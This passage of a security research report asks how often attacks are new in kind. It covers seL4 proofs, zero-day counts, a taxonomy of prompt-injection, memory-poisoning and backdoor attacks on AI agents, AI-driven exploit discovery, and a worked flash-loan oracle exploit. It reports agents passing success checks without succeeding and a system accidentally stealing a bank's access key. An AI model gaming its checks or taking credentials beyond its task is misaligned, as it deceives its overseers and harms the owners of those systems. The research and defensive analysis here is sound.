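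The affected processors still calculated the right answers, so Spectre didn't disprove seL4's correctness and integrity theorems, which don't cover timing. The confidentiality theorem also still held for the channels in its model. But an owner could not conclude from these theorems that secrets on a real computer were safe. Whether Spectre belonged to a new attack class depends on how broadly the classes are defined. Timing leaks were old, but few designers had considered that instructions a program never officially carried out could reveal its secrets. The 2013 exclusion covered both, although readers at the time would have had little idea how serious the problem would turn out to be.

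Later work has tried to bring timing into the proofs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes time protection, which Ge and colleagues developed for seL4. It deals with the processor's hidden state, such as the contents of its caches, and doesn't need a list of timing attacks. The kernel must either divide each part of that state, so that two programs never share it, or reset it before the processor switches from one program to the other. The kernel must also wait until a fixed time before it starts the second program, because the length of the reset could otherwise leak information.

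Dividing the larger caches into fixed regions uses memory poorly, and the kernel has to wait as long as the slowest possible switch would take. Some of the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested offered no way to reset parts of their hidden state, so the kernel couldn't close every channel. Sison's group and ETH Zürich have since worked on an experimental processor, based on the open RISC-V design, with instructions for the necessary resets and the wait. The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is still unfinished, and it will apply only to hardware with such features.

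The other proofs have advanced unevenly. The seL4 project has announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which completes the security proofs for those processors under the listed assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also reports security proofs for 64-bit RISC-V, but only functional correctness for 64-bit x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. Work on the real-time scheduling features continues. In 2024, the seL4 project counted 18 of seL4's 32 configurations as verified, so a computer running seL4 may not be running a version that the proofs cover.

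### Completeness within a model and completeness of the model

A proof can be complete within its model, in the sense that no attack the model can express will succeed. The proof can't establish whether the model includes everything an attacker can do, because that depends on facts outside the model. Adding time protection would make seL4's model larger, but the new proof would depend on the manufacturer's promise that the listed features make up all the hidden state. If a later processor had an extra buffer that the reset missed, secrets might leak through it even though the proof was still mathematically valid.

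The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people must check them by other means. They also acknowledge that the part of the proof covering the kernel's own use of memory is weaker, because they had to work out the necessary conditions themselves and the proof checker can't detect a missing one.

The specification can also differ from what people want. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish exactly what people stated, which may not be what they meant. Sison gives the example of the seL4 manual, which describes what programmers should expect when they call the kernel. Nobody has yet fully proved that the abstract specification meets those expectations. This is hardest to prove for calls that wait for another program to act, though his group has nearly finished proofs for some of these.

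In terms of the blocked routes described in the previous section, a proof blocks every route inside its model, including those nobody has thought of, and leaves the attacker with the best route outside it. That may leave very little for someone who can only send requests over a network, but it leaves more for someone who can run a program on the same processor or replace a network card. The defender still has a short list of assumptions to watch, which is better than guessing where a new attack might come from. However, this only helps with assumptions that somebody noticed and wrote down.

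## How many real attacks are new in kind?

An incomplete specification may still be good enough if attackers rarely need anything outside it. The best public evidence on this concerns zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers know about or exploit before the defender has a fix. They are a demanding test because they are among attackers' most advanced tools.

### Zero-days and their variants

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. The group's totals were 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023.

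All 90 flaws were new in the sense that no patch existed, but most were of a known kind. About 35% were memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch. Many of the others were injection flaws, including SQL injection, or failures to check who was making a request. Charrier and colleagues thought the class of one Android flaw, and the route to it, might not have been publicly documented before, although they had seen attackers use the same route with a different kind of flaw.

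Older figures show a similar pattern. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, examined 58 zero-days for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. Memory corruption accounted for 39 of them, and only two of the 58 stood out as novel. Both were part of an iPhone attack called FORCEDENTRY. The first exploited an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space the program has set aside for it. Integer overflows are a very old class of flaw, but the researchers were impressed by how much the attackers had built on this one. The second escaped from a sandbox, a restricted area for running risky code, using only errors in the program's logic, where attackers normally use memory corruption. On the ladder of novelty described earlier, both look like new techniques in known classes.

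Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days found in 2022 were variants of vulnerabilities that were already public, compared with a quarter in 2020. In a talk halfway through 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among the 18 zero-days found by then and explained how they arose. Apple's patch for one iPhone flaw checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. The patch for a Windows flaw blocked the path that the sample exploit had taken, so attackers reached the same fault by another path, which is almost the simplest form of the nearest unblocked strategy.

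Later code changes can also undo a complete patch. Stone (2022) traced a flaw in the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Developers fixed it fully in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code. It remained until January 2022, when Apple fixed it again because attackers were using it.

Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, thought the large share of variants was unsurprising, because attackers take the easiest route. On some Android phones, attackers didn't even need a zero-day, because published flaws still worked where the manufacturer had not passed on the fix.

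### Why the counts probably understate novelty

All these figures cover only detected and disclosed zero-days. The total rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributes most of the rise to better detection and more disclosure. Twelve of the 58 would probably have stayed unknown if Apple and Google's Android team hadn't begun to mark exploited flaws in their security notices. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's original count of 75 for 2024, which has since been revised to 78. It also gives 63 for 2022, where the older Google series has 41, so it would be unwise to read the two series as one trend.

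Two novel cases out of 58 is best taken as a low estimate. Investigators mostly look for signs they recognise, so they are more likely to miss a new kind of attack than another memory error. Google gives the example of zero-click exploits, which need no action from the victim. These often leave no visible sign, and vendors don't always realise which of their components an outsider can reach. Nobody publicly disclosed one in 2022, although Google knew that several attackers were using them.

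The share also depends on how good the defences are. Stone expected that attackers would have to find new classes of bug in new places once zero-days became hard to produce, but she saw little sign of this in 2021. Browsers have since provided a partial test. Their makers added several general protections, and browser zero-days fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. In 2025 they made up less than a tenth of the total, though Charrier and colleagues suspect attackers have also become better at hiding. Attackers turned to operating systems and to business equipment such as firewalls, where old classes of flaw still worked. They also found some new ways past newer protections on phones. So far, stronger defences seem to have moved attackers mainly to different targets and sometimes to different techniques, both of which are easier than inventing a new class of attack.

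### What catalogues can measure

Public catalogues give another rough measure, though they can overstate how often new kinds of attack appear. MITRE's ATT&CK has gained six tactics since 2015, or about one every two years. Two of those changes, the split of Defense Evasion and the late addition of Impact, did not record a new kind of attack.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually direct measurement of how much a count of attacks depends on who compiles it. The paper reviews attacks on AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to call tools, run code and carry out tasks in several steps. Two coders separately listed the distinct attacks in the literature. One found 280 and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 attacks they found between them appeared on both lists. They put 79% of these shared attacks in the same one of eight broad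 classes, so most of their disagreement was about what counts as a separate attack. Counts of classes may be somewhat more dependable than counts of attacks, at least once people have agreed on the classes.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Suppose a defender has sorted 200 incidents into classes, and 6 of the classes contain a single incident each. A method developed by Alan Turing during the Second World War, and later published by I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next incident will belong to a class not yet on the list:

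P(new class) ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and n is the number of observations, so the estimate is 6/200, or 3%. Each of those 6 incidents belongs to a class that doesn't appear among the other 199, so it would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next incident should be new about as often, in 3% of cases. At that rate, the defender could expect to see a new class after about 33 more incidents.

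The estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 200 incidents guarantees only that the typical error is under about 7 percentage points. The estimate is usually much more accurate, but it relies on a count of only six.

The share of attacks that are new in kind also depends on what the defender counts as a class. Charrier and colleagues report that 20 vendors had exactly one zero-day each in 2025. If each vendor is a class, dividing 20 by the year's 90 zero-days gives a roughly 22% chance that the next one would affect a vendor not yet on that year's list. Sorting the same 90 cases into a few broad types of flaw would give a much lower figure.

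Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. He compares this to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an individual, and inputs that make the program behave the same way, for instance by following the same path through its code, belong to one species.

If a week of fuzzing finds no errors, the tester can still estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. Böhme reasons that any such input must belong to a species that hasn't appeared yet, so the chance of an error can't exceed the chance of a new species, which the tester can estimate from the species seen only once. He tested this and related estimates on six open-source programs, with the equivalent of about eight months of fuzzing, and found that they were reasonably accurate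 and improved with more inputs.

The guarantee covers only inputs that the fuzzer can produce, and it requires the chance of drawing each species to stay roughly constant. AFL, the widely used fuzzer that Böhme ran for his tests, broke the second condition to some extent because it concentrated on inputs similar to those that had reached new parts of the program, but this effect faded as the run continued.

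### What it costs to find the next bug

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured how the number of discoveries grows with computing power, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

In one hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with a fuzzer on 25,000 machines, so it runs the same fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, then finds and fixes five new critical bugs. An attacker running that fuzzer on 250 million machines would then find at most about five more in a month, because the easy bugs turn up first and those that remain are less and less likely to appear in any one run.

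This result is encouraging for a large defender, and it helps explain why attackers prefer variants, since returning to a flaw that somebody has already found takes little effort. But it applies only when both sides use the same fuzzer. An attacker with a different method may easily reach bugs that the defender's machines would almost never find. Using AI systems to look for vulnerabilities by reading code may be such a method.

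### When the attacker chooses the class

Unlike a beetle that an ecologist is trying to net, an attacker can study a defence and avoid it. This breaks the assumption that each attack class keeps a stable probability.

Even if attackers don't adapt, new classes of attack can make up a much larger share of successful attacks than of attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which 3% belong to classes the defender has never seen. The defence stops 99% of the 970 familiar attempts and none of the 30 unfamiliar ones. About 10 familiar attacks and all 30 unfamiliar ones succeed, so about three-quarters of the successful attacks are new in kind, compared with 3% of attempts. A better defence against known classes would raise that share while reducing the total harm.

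If attackers do adapt, the 3% becomes unreliable. An attacker who learns that the defender has closed the familiar classes will consider an unguarded one, and may choose it because it is missing from the defender's records. The number of classes seen once reflects a period in which familiar attacks still worked and most attackers had no reason to try anything else, so it doesn't measure how easily they could switch to an unguarded class. The estimate can still be useful for accidents, or for careless attackers who try the same things everywhere.

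### How new technology creates classes

The estimate also assumes that the set of possible attack classes stays the same, but the set can grow. In prompt injection, for example, a language model follows instructions hidden in the data it reads. This attack could not occur until developers connected language models to other people's data, so even a perfect record of earlier incidents would not have helped defenders predict it. They would have had more warning from tracking the new capabilities their organisation was adding to its systems.

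By July 2026, Truong-Le and colleagues had reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and identified 284 distinct attacks. They assigned each attack to one class based on its main cause.

| Class | Attacks | What the attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and action-layer attacks | 70 | Misleading descriptions or behaviour of the tools an agent can use |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | Instructions placed in content the agent reads |
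| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | Malicious add-ons, packages or other components |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | Hostile entries in information the agent stores or looks up |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | The agent's ability to run commands, browse or change files |
| Backdoors | 19 | Hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | The trust that one agent places in another's output |
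| Goal and planning manipulation | 11 | Steps that look valid separately but together do harm |

These figures can't show how common the attacks are, because some of the 284 happened in the wild, while researchers demonstrated others in test environments or only described them in theory. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't work on them either. The smallest class has 11 attacks, so no class has only one and the estimate is zero. If we count each distinct attack as its own class, every class has only one and the estimate is 100%. Both results come from how the reviewers built the list, which merges repeated reports of the same attack and has no class for a single unusual one.

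Probably fewer than eight of these classes are new in the sense of breaking a new assumption. Malicious packages and backdoors, such as the one in the altered compiler described earlier, were familiar long before language models. At least by the narrower description that separates prompt injection from SQL injection, the new element seems to be that ordinary language can act as an instruction wherever a model reads it. Nearly all the attacks in the prompt-injection class rely on this, as do many of those that use tool descriptions or stored memories. In the stored-memory class, 31 of the 34 attacks take effect only when the agent later retrieves the hostile entry, so a defence that inspects one exchange at a time can miss them.

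Defenders have had about four years to respond to prompt injection, with modest results so far. Across all eight classes, Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases of a source linking a safeguard to an attack. Researchers had tested 278 of these pairings, and the safeguard gave strong protection in 32.

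## Do AI systems invent new kinds of attack or recombine known ones?

New classes of attack have been rare so far, but that record comes almost entirely from human attackers. AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers and write working exploits for many of them. If they also invented new classes more often than people do, the past record would be a poor guide for defenders.

### What would count as evidence

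An old attack can easily pass for a new one when a language model produces it, because models train on much of what security researchers have published. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, saw signs of this when they asked a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, to exploit some known flaws in the Linux operating system. In a few cases, the model referred to published walkthroughs. They relied mainly on zero-days, flaws that nobody had found before, because the model can't have memorised them. But a model can still find a new flaw by a well-known method, so a new bug is only weak evidence of a new technique and even weaker evidence of a new class of attack.

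A better test is to give the model a problem that an expert has solved without publishing the solution. A model that finds the same solution can't have copied it, although this shows only that it can reach an idea somebody has already had. To show that an idea is new to everyone, an expert has to search for earlier versions of it. Testing the attack on unrelated targets also helps, because an attack that works on products from several makers probably exploits an assumption they share rather than one programmer's mistake. Researchers also need a record of who supplied each step, since a person who rewords the question and picks out the one good answer may have done most of the inventing.

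### Rediscovering an unpublished technique

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) provides some evidence of all these kinds. Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing website security. In August 2026 he presented the HTTP Terminator, an automated system that devises attacks on websites and tries them on live sites.

The system works on desync attacks. Many websites have a front-end server that receives requests from all visitors and passes them over a shared connection to a back-end server. If the two servers divide the requests at different points, part of an attacker's request can affect another visitor's. In bad cases, the site matches responses to the wrong visitors and sends the attacker pages meant for other people, sometimes with their login credentials. Kettle revived interest in these attacks in 2019 and has spent four years studying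 them. In PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), a summary of the work, he says he chose the topic because he would be able to tell if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery.

Early in the project, he tested whether models could rediscover a technique he had invented but never published. A front-end server sometimes rewrites part of a request before passing it on, and an outsider can't see the result directly. Almost all servers limit the length of a request's headers, the lines that come before its main content. If rewriting makes the headers longer, they reach the back-end server's limit sooner, so the technique uses that limit to measure the change.

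The best OpenAI and Anthropic models then available never found this technique when Kettle asked in general terms how to detect rewriting. They found it 5% of the time when he asked about one specific kind of rewriting and ruled out an answer that is often useless in practice. He then added a hint, his own older trick from which he had developed the technique. Success fell to 0% because the models kept borrowing the trick's use of timing and missed the idea of using a limit as a measuring device. Shortly before publication, he repeated the test with newer models, and the same hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 30%.

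The improvement is large, but it concerns a single technique, and the hint contained much of the solution. Even the 5% depended on an expert who knew which answer to exclude. However, Kettle had started from the same trick himself, so the newer model took much the same step he had.

### From standards documents to working attacks

When Kettle asked a model for novel attacks, he mostly got old ones, many of which seemed to come from his own research. The best were obscure enough that a newcomer to the field could mistake them for new. He concluded that asking the same question thousands of times wouldn't help, so he varied the source material instead. He took 138 standards documents that define how web and email servers should communicate and cut them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model had to base one to five attacks on each fragment. Removing duplicates left 30,000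 candidates.

The system tried these candidate attacks on 30,000 websites whose owners allow such testing. It sent an ordinary request with a predictable response and a candidate attack over a separate connection. If the ordinary request then got a different response, the candidate had interfered with somebody else's traffic. The check didn't depend on how a candidate worked, so it could detect kinds of desync that Kettle didn't know existed. It led to roughly 700 vulnerable targets.

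The candidate attack that compromised the most systems came from a sentence about a content type, a label that states what kind of data a message contains. Kettle writes that he would never have paid the sentence much attention. The label belongs in certain server responses, but the AI system put it in a request, and the attack exposed more than 200 websites running several different server products. The AI system had also proposed an original place for the harmful text, but that version failed on every target. The successful version combined the unexpected label with an attack pattern researchers already knew.

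The models were much worse at turning a weakness into a demonstrated attack. Kettle calls their understanding of this step terrible, and says that even the strongest made beginners' mistakes. He used ordinary code to judge whether an attack had succeeded. At first the agents found ways to pass its checks without succeeding, so he added more until the false reports stopped. At this stage the agents also proposed 16 ways to mix up responses more reliably, and one survived testing. It removed a timing problem that attackers could previously overcome only by sending a flood of requests, which often failed.

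### How new were the findings?

Kettle also used each discovery to look for others, which he calls a cascade. An accidental memory leak on one site led him to add a check for responses with a suspicious mixture of text and binary data. The new check found a server that sent two different responses to a single request, a behaviour he named "response forking". Unlike known desync attacks, it doesn't rely on a disagreement about the length of a message. In theory it could still send visitors each other's pages, but it didn't do so on that site, and he hasn't found another site where it does.

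Kettle then gave the system the evidence for each finding and asked it for possible explanations and their wider implications. In explaining the content-type attack, the system noted that a server may use the same code to read requests and responses, and will then treat requests according to rules meant for responses. In some runs, it also concluded that a request could exploit any feature meant for responses. Kettle recognised that this could matter far beyond desync attacks and that it explained server behaviour that had puzzled him before. He named it shared-parser confusion, after the parser, the code that reads a message and works out its parts.

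On the ladder of novelty, the findings range from variants to possible new classes.

| Finding | Who supplied it | Evidence so far | Level of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New desync triggers | The system, from human-selected documents | Worked on many live sites | New techniques in a known class, and some variants |
| More reliable mixing-up of responses | The system, on a problem set by a human | Worked on every target with a suitable back-end | New technique in a known class |
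| Response forking | The system triggered it and a human worked out what it was | Seen on a live site but not exploited | Possible new class |
| Shared-parser confusion | The system proposed it and a human recognised and validated it | Explains attacks that worked on several server products | Probably a new class, narrowly described |

Shared-parser confusion has the best claim to be a new class because it breaks a different assumption, that outsiders can reach only the code written to handle requests. However, the attacks that demonstrate it so far are desync attacks, and its wider importance is still largely a prediction. Kettle searched for prior art and found that Orange Tsai had published a partly similar attack on the Apache web server. Kettle says Tsai hadn't generalised it to other servers, which would make the generalisation the new part.

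Kettle was judging the novelty of his own work in his own field, and PortSwigger has used lessons from the project in a commercial product. PortSwigger describes shared-parser confusion as "a genuinely new class of vulnerability", whereas the full paper's conclusion calls it a novel attack concept. An independent expert might consider it less novel. It would be harder to dispute that the attacks work, since the developers of Apache Traffic Server have patched one of the flaws and a bank traced another to a misconfigured server. The system had accidentally stolen a working access key from that bank.

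### Automated research on AI agents

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, automated a similar process in July, with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex as the targets. Their system must state why an attack should work, and what result would refute that explanation, before it writes the attack. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, one of them from a successful attack, and only if

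(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in three tests give 0.8 and pass, but three in six give 0.5 and fail. The rule reduces the chance that one lucky attack will count as a discovery.

The system produced 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. According to one, a series of edits, each harmless alone, can together remove a security check from a software project. To test the explanations, they allowed a single attempt at attacking each task that the system hadn't seen. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival search method.

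Some of that gap may be due to the choice of models, because the rival methods searched for attacks with a different model from the one that ran the new system. Replaying the attacks already published with the three benchmarks succeeded about 37% of the time on average, and on one benchmark it did slightly better than the new system.

All the attacks were forms of prompt injection, and reviews of attacks on AI agents already include a class for attacks whose steps are harmful only in combination. The study therefore shows new attacks in known classes and probably some new techniques. A success rate measures how well an attack works, not whether it is new. The explanations may be more useful to defenders than the attacks, since Mao and colleagues reduced the success rate on one benchmark by about 41 percentage points when they removed the conditions that the explanations identified.

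### New bugs and familiar methods

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview has some of the strongest evidence that AI can find new bugs. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The software compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other, and an attacker could supply a number so far out of range that the subtraction overflowed. The number then counted as both below one limit and above another, which should have been impossible, and the computer crashed. Integer overflows are a familiar kind of bug, but this one mattered only in combination with two other mistakes, and the model connected all three.

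Mythos Preview was also far better than its predecessors at writing exploits. In a test on Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's protections absent, it produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. It also combined two, three and sometimes four flaws to take full control of Linux machines. Carlini and colleagues say the flaws and the combinations were new but the exploitation techniques were well understood. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, so outsiders could check only a small part of the report.

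A follow-up in May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence of a new technique. It describes a benchmark of 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the flaws and their patches and had to write exploits. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in 21 cases, and no other model did so in the same set-up.

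Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, recognised the plan behind one of these exploits. He had discussed it privately with another expert, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. The model made it work although, as far as Lee knew, nobody had published anything about the technique. This was in effect an accidental test of whether the model could rediscover an idea that experts had already had.

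Cheng and colleagues report that, in a second benchmark of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times using the flaw it had been given and 69 more times using a different one. A list of the intended routes would not have covered those 69 successes.

Other systems did less well when they had to find their own way into a network. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that began inside a network. More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%, so part of the difficulty was knowing where to look. The systems also altered their attack code to get past defences and found flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in the AI tool ComfyUI that let an attacker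 write files. These results include new bugs and variants, but no new class of attack.

Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used AI agents to find about 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel. More than 20 of the underlying bugs now have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One had survived more than four years of automated testing and human review. This kind of search is good at finding new bugs but unlikely to find a new class of flaw, because the general procedure includes choosing which classes to look for. For Apple's operating system, the researchers gave the agents a list of classes to try on each component.

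### Results since August 2026

Later discoveries have been more serious but not clearly more novel. In August, a researcher at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over servers that run PHP, the language behind as much as 70% of websites. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, the attack uses memory-handling errors in PHP that people had thought extremely hard to exploit. Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java* reports that in November Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find a critical flaw in Java that could give an attacker remote access to internal systems.

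Figures from Google's Threat Intelligence Group also suggest that AI finds serious bugs. Half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's researchers think this is largely because people point AI tools at the most sensitive software. One AI-discovered flaw, which attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure, was a command injection, an old class of flaw. But Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, argues in Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say* that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are difficult to exploit.

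The skill needed to find a bug has also fallen. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) is a reporter's account of finding a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use. The reporter had no coding experience and found it in six hours with two free AI models. In *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, Arghire (2026) reports that attackers have begun using groups of AI agents to turn flaws into working attacks. Defenders may therefore face many more attacks of known kinds, whether or not AI ever invents a new kind.

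### Exploiting smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Anthropic considers these contracts a good test of AI systems because researchers can run an exploit in simulation and measure its value in dollars. It worked with the MATS research programme to build SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

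Models could have read about most of those attacks, so the most informative results concern 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of these exploits, worth $4.6 million in simulation, according to CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits*. Schneier notes in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* that Opus 4.5's training data ran to June 2025, so that model could still have learned about any of the exploits that happened before then.

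Cheng and colleagues later tested newer models on 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, later than any of the models' training data. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 for a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Much of that lead arose because no other model exploited every contract. The total depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held, and is weak evidence of how original the attacks were. A human attacker had already shown that each contract had an exploitable flaw.

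A separate experiment tested AI agents without that advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that the agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5's exploits earned $3,694 in simulation and cost about $3,476 to find, so an automated search for new bugs could just about pay for itself with the models of late 2025. Neither experiment provides evidence of a new class of attack.

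### Is recombination enough?

Carlini and colleagues are not much reassured that Mythos Preview used familiar techniques, because most people who write exploits also reuse known classes. Google's record of zero-days supports this, since few of them are novel. Kettle's unpublished technique was adapted from an older trick. If human invention is mostly moving an idea from one setting to another, then a system that does this 30,000 times and tests every result is inventing too.

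The opposing view is that AI systems do the detailed work while a person still supplies the decisive idea. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* gives the clearest record of this, describing a flaw that Claude found in the nginx web server. Claude's first full exploit was powerful but needed settings that few real servers would have. Two researchers then asked Claude, in separate sessions, whether a weaker attack could work without those settings. Claude said it was impossible in one session but produced a working exploit on its first attempt in the other. Calif concludes that Claude could test such ideas faster than people, but didn't come up with them.

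Bajaj and colleagues had a similar experience with their Linux bug. A safety check kept stopping the program before the exploit could continue, and the agent spent two days trying to get round it. A human expert then used an unrelated networking component to delay one step, and the agent finished with further guidance. The expert's idea also combined existing parts of the kernel, but ones that the agent hadn't connected. Kettle likewise found that his system made useful small connections but struggled with broader ones that he could see. The disagreement may therefore mostly be about how far apart the combined ideas can be.

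That distance appears to be growing. The agent in the Linux case ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview combined two flaws without human help after the initial instructions. One was in how local programs exchange messages and the other in the network traffic scheduler. Carlini and colleagues had given it a list of known flaws to choose from, but it worked out how to combine them.

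Shared-parser confusion doesn't fit the opposing view very well either, because the system proposed the generalisation in at least some runs. Kettle asked for wider implications and recognised which answer was important. No automatic test could have made that judgement for him, though one could easily check whether a desync trigger worked. He advises researchers who don't want to compete with AI to choose topics that are extremely hard to evaluate automatically.

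The need for automatic tests may also help explain why the other studies found no new classes. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because existing tools can confirm them reliably. An attack that broke an unfamiliar assumption might not have caused a crash or earned a point on a benchmark. Kettle's check registered any unexplained change in another visitor's response, and only his study produced candidates for new classes. A single study can't show how often AI systems will produce them.

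Recombining known steps is enough to defeat a defence that lists complete attacks. One hundred known steps can form 100 million sequences of four, and even if almost all of them are useless, nobody can list the rest in advance. A defence that makes one step impossible, such as the web server's check on file names, stops every sequence that depends on that step. It would keep working against systems that only recombine known steps, but an attack that broke a different assumption could get past it on the first attempt.

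## What did attackers find in decentralised finance that its designers had not listed?

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of exchanges, lenders and other financial services that run as smart contracts on blockchains. Anyone can use these services, and any contract can call another. An attacker can therefore combine steps from several services, including ones whose designers knew nothing of each other, and profit immediately if the combination works.

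### Pools, price oracles and flash loans

An automated exchange holds a pool of two assets and lets anyone swap one for the other. In the most common design, a pool with x tokens and y dollars (or rather tokens that track the dollar) follows the rule

x × y = k

where k stays the same in every trade, apart from fees. The price of a token is y/x. A buyer adds dollars and removes tokens, so every purchase raises the price, and a purchase that is large compared with the pool raises it a lot.

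A lending contract needs a price for the borrower's collateral, but it can't fetch one from a website by itself. It reads the price from a price oracle, which is any source that supplies prices to contracts. A common choice was the current price on an automated exchange on the same blockchain, because this didn't require trust in an outside company.

A flash loan, which has no counterpart in ordinary banking, is a loan made without collateral that must be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan, so a contract can lend a stranger any amount it holds. By September 2020 the largest provider, Aave, had more than $1 billion available on these terms, for a fee of 0.09%.

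### A toy attack

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $200,000, so a token costs $200. A borrower takes a flash loan of $200,000 and swaps it all for tokens. The pool now has $400,000, and the rule leaves it with 500 tokens, so the borrower receives the other 500. The price in the pool has risen to $400,000/500, or $800 per token.

Another contract reads its prices from this pool and lends up to 75% of the value of any tokens it receives as security. It values the borrower's 500 tokens at $400,000 and lends $300,000. The borrower repays the flash loan, keeps $100,000 before fees and abandons the tokens. They are still worth about $200 each everywhere else, so the lender has lost about $200,000. Half of that went to the borrower. The other half is in the pool, where other traders can collect it by selling tokens until the price falls back to $200.

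Every contract ran as coded. The exchange kept x × y constant, the flash lender got its money back, and the other lender advanced exactly 75% of the value it had calculated. Proofs like those for seL4 could have shown that each contract met its own specification. The mistake was in the assumption connecting the exchange to the second lender, that the pool price was close to what the tokens would fetch elsewhere.

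The borrower's profit depends heavily on the size of the purchase. If the pool starts with D dollars and the borrower swaps in m times that amount, the profit before fees is D × m × (0.75m − 0.25).

| Dollars swapped in | Tokens received | New price | Amount lent | Borrower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 | $312.50 | $46,875 | −$3,125 |
| 66,667 | 250 | $356 | $66,667 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 500 | $800 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
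| 400,000 | 667 | $1,800 | $900,000 | $500,000 |

The attack loses money unless the borrower can put in at least a third of the pool's dollars. Beyond that point, the profit grows faster than the amount put in, until the lender runs out of money. A designer who assumed that attackers would be short of cash might reasonably have thought a large pool was safe.

### The bZx attacks

In February 2020, two attacks took money from people who lent through bZx, a service for trading with borrowed funds. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs both attacks from public blockchain records.

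The attack of 18 February was close to the toy case. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, at the two exchanges that bZx used as its oracle. This raised the price bZx used for sUSD to about two and a half times the price elsewhere. The attacker then bought much more sUSD from a third seller at the normal price, deposited all of it with bZx as security and borrowed 6,799 ether. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had made about $635,000 and paid $119 in transaction fees.

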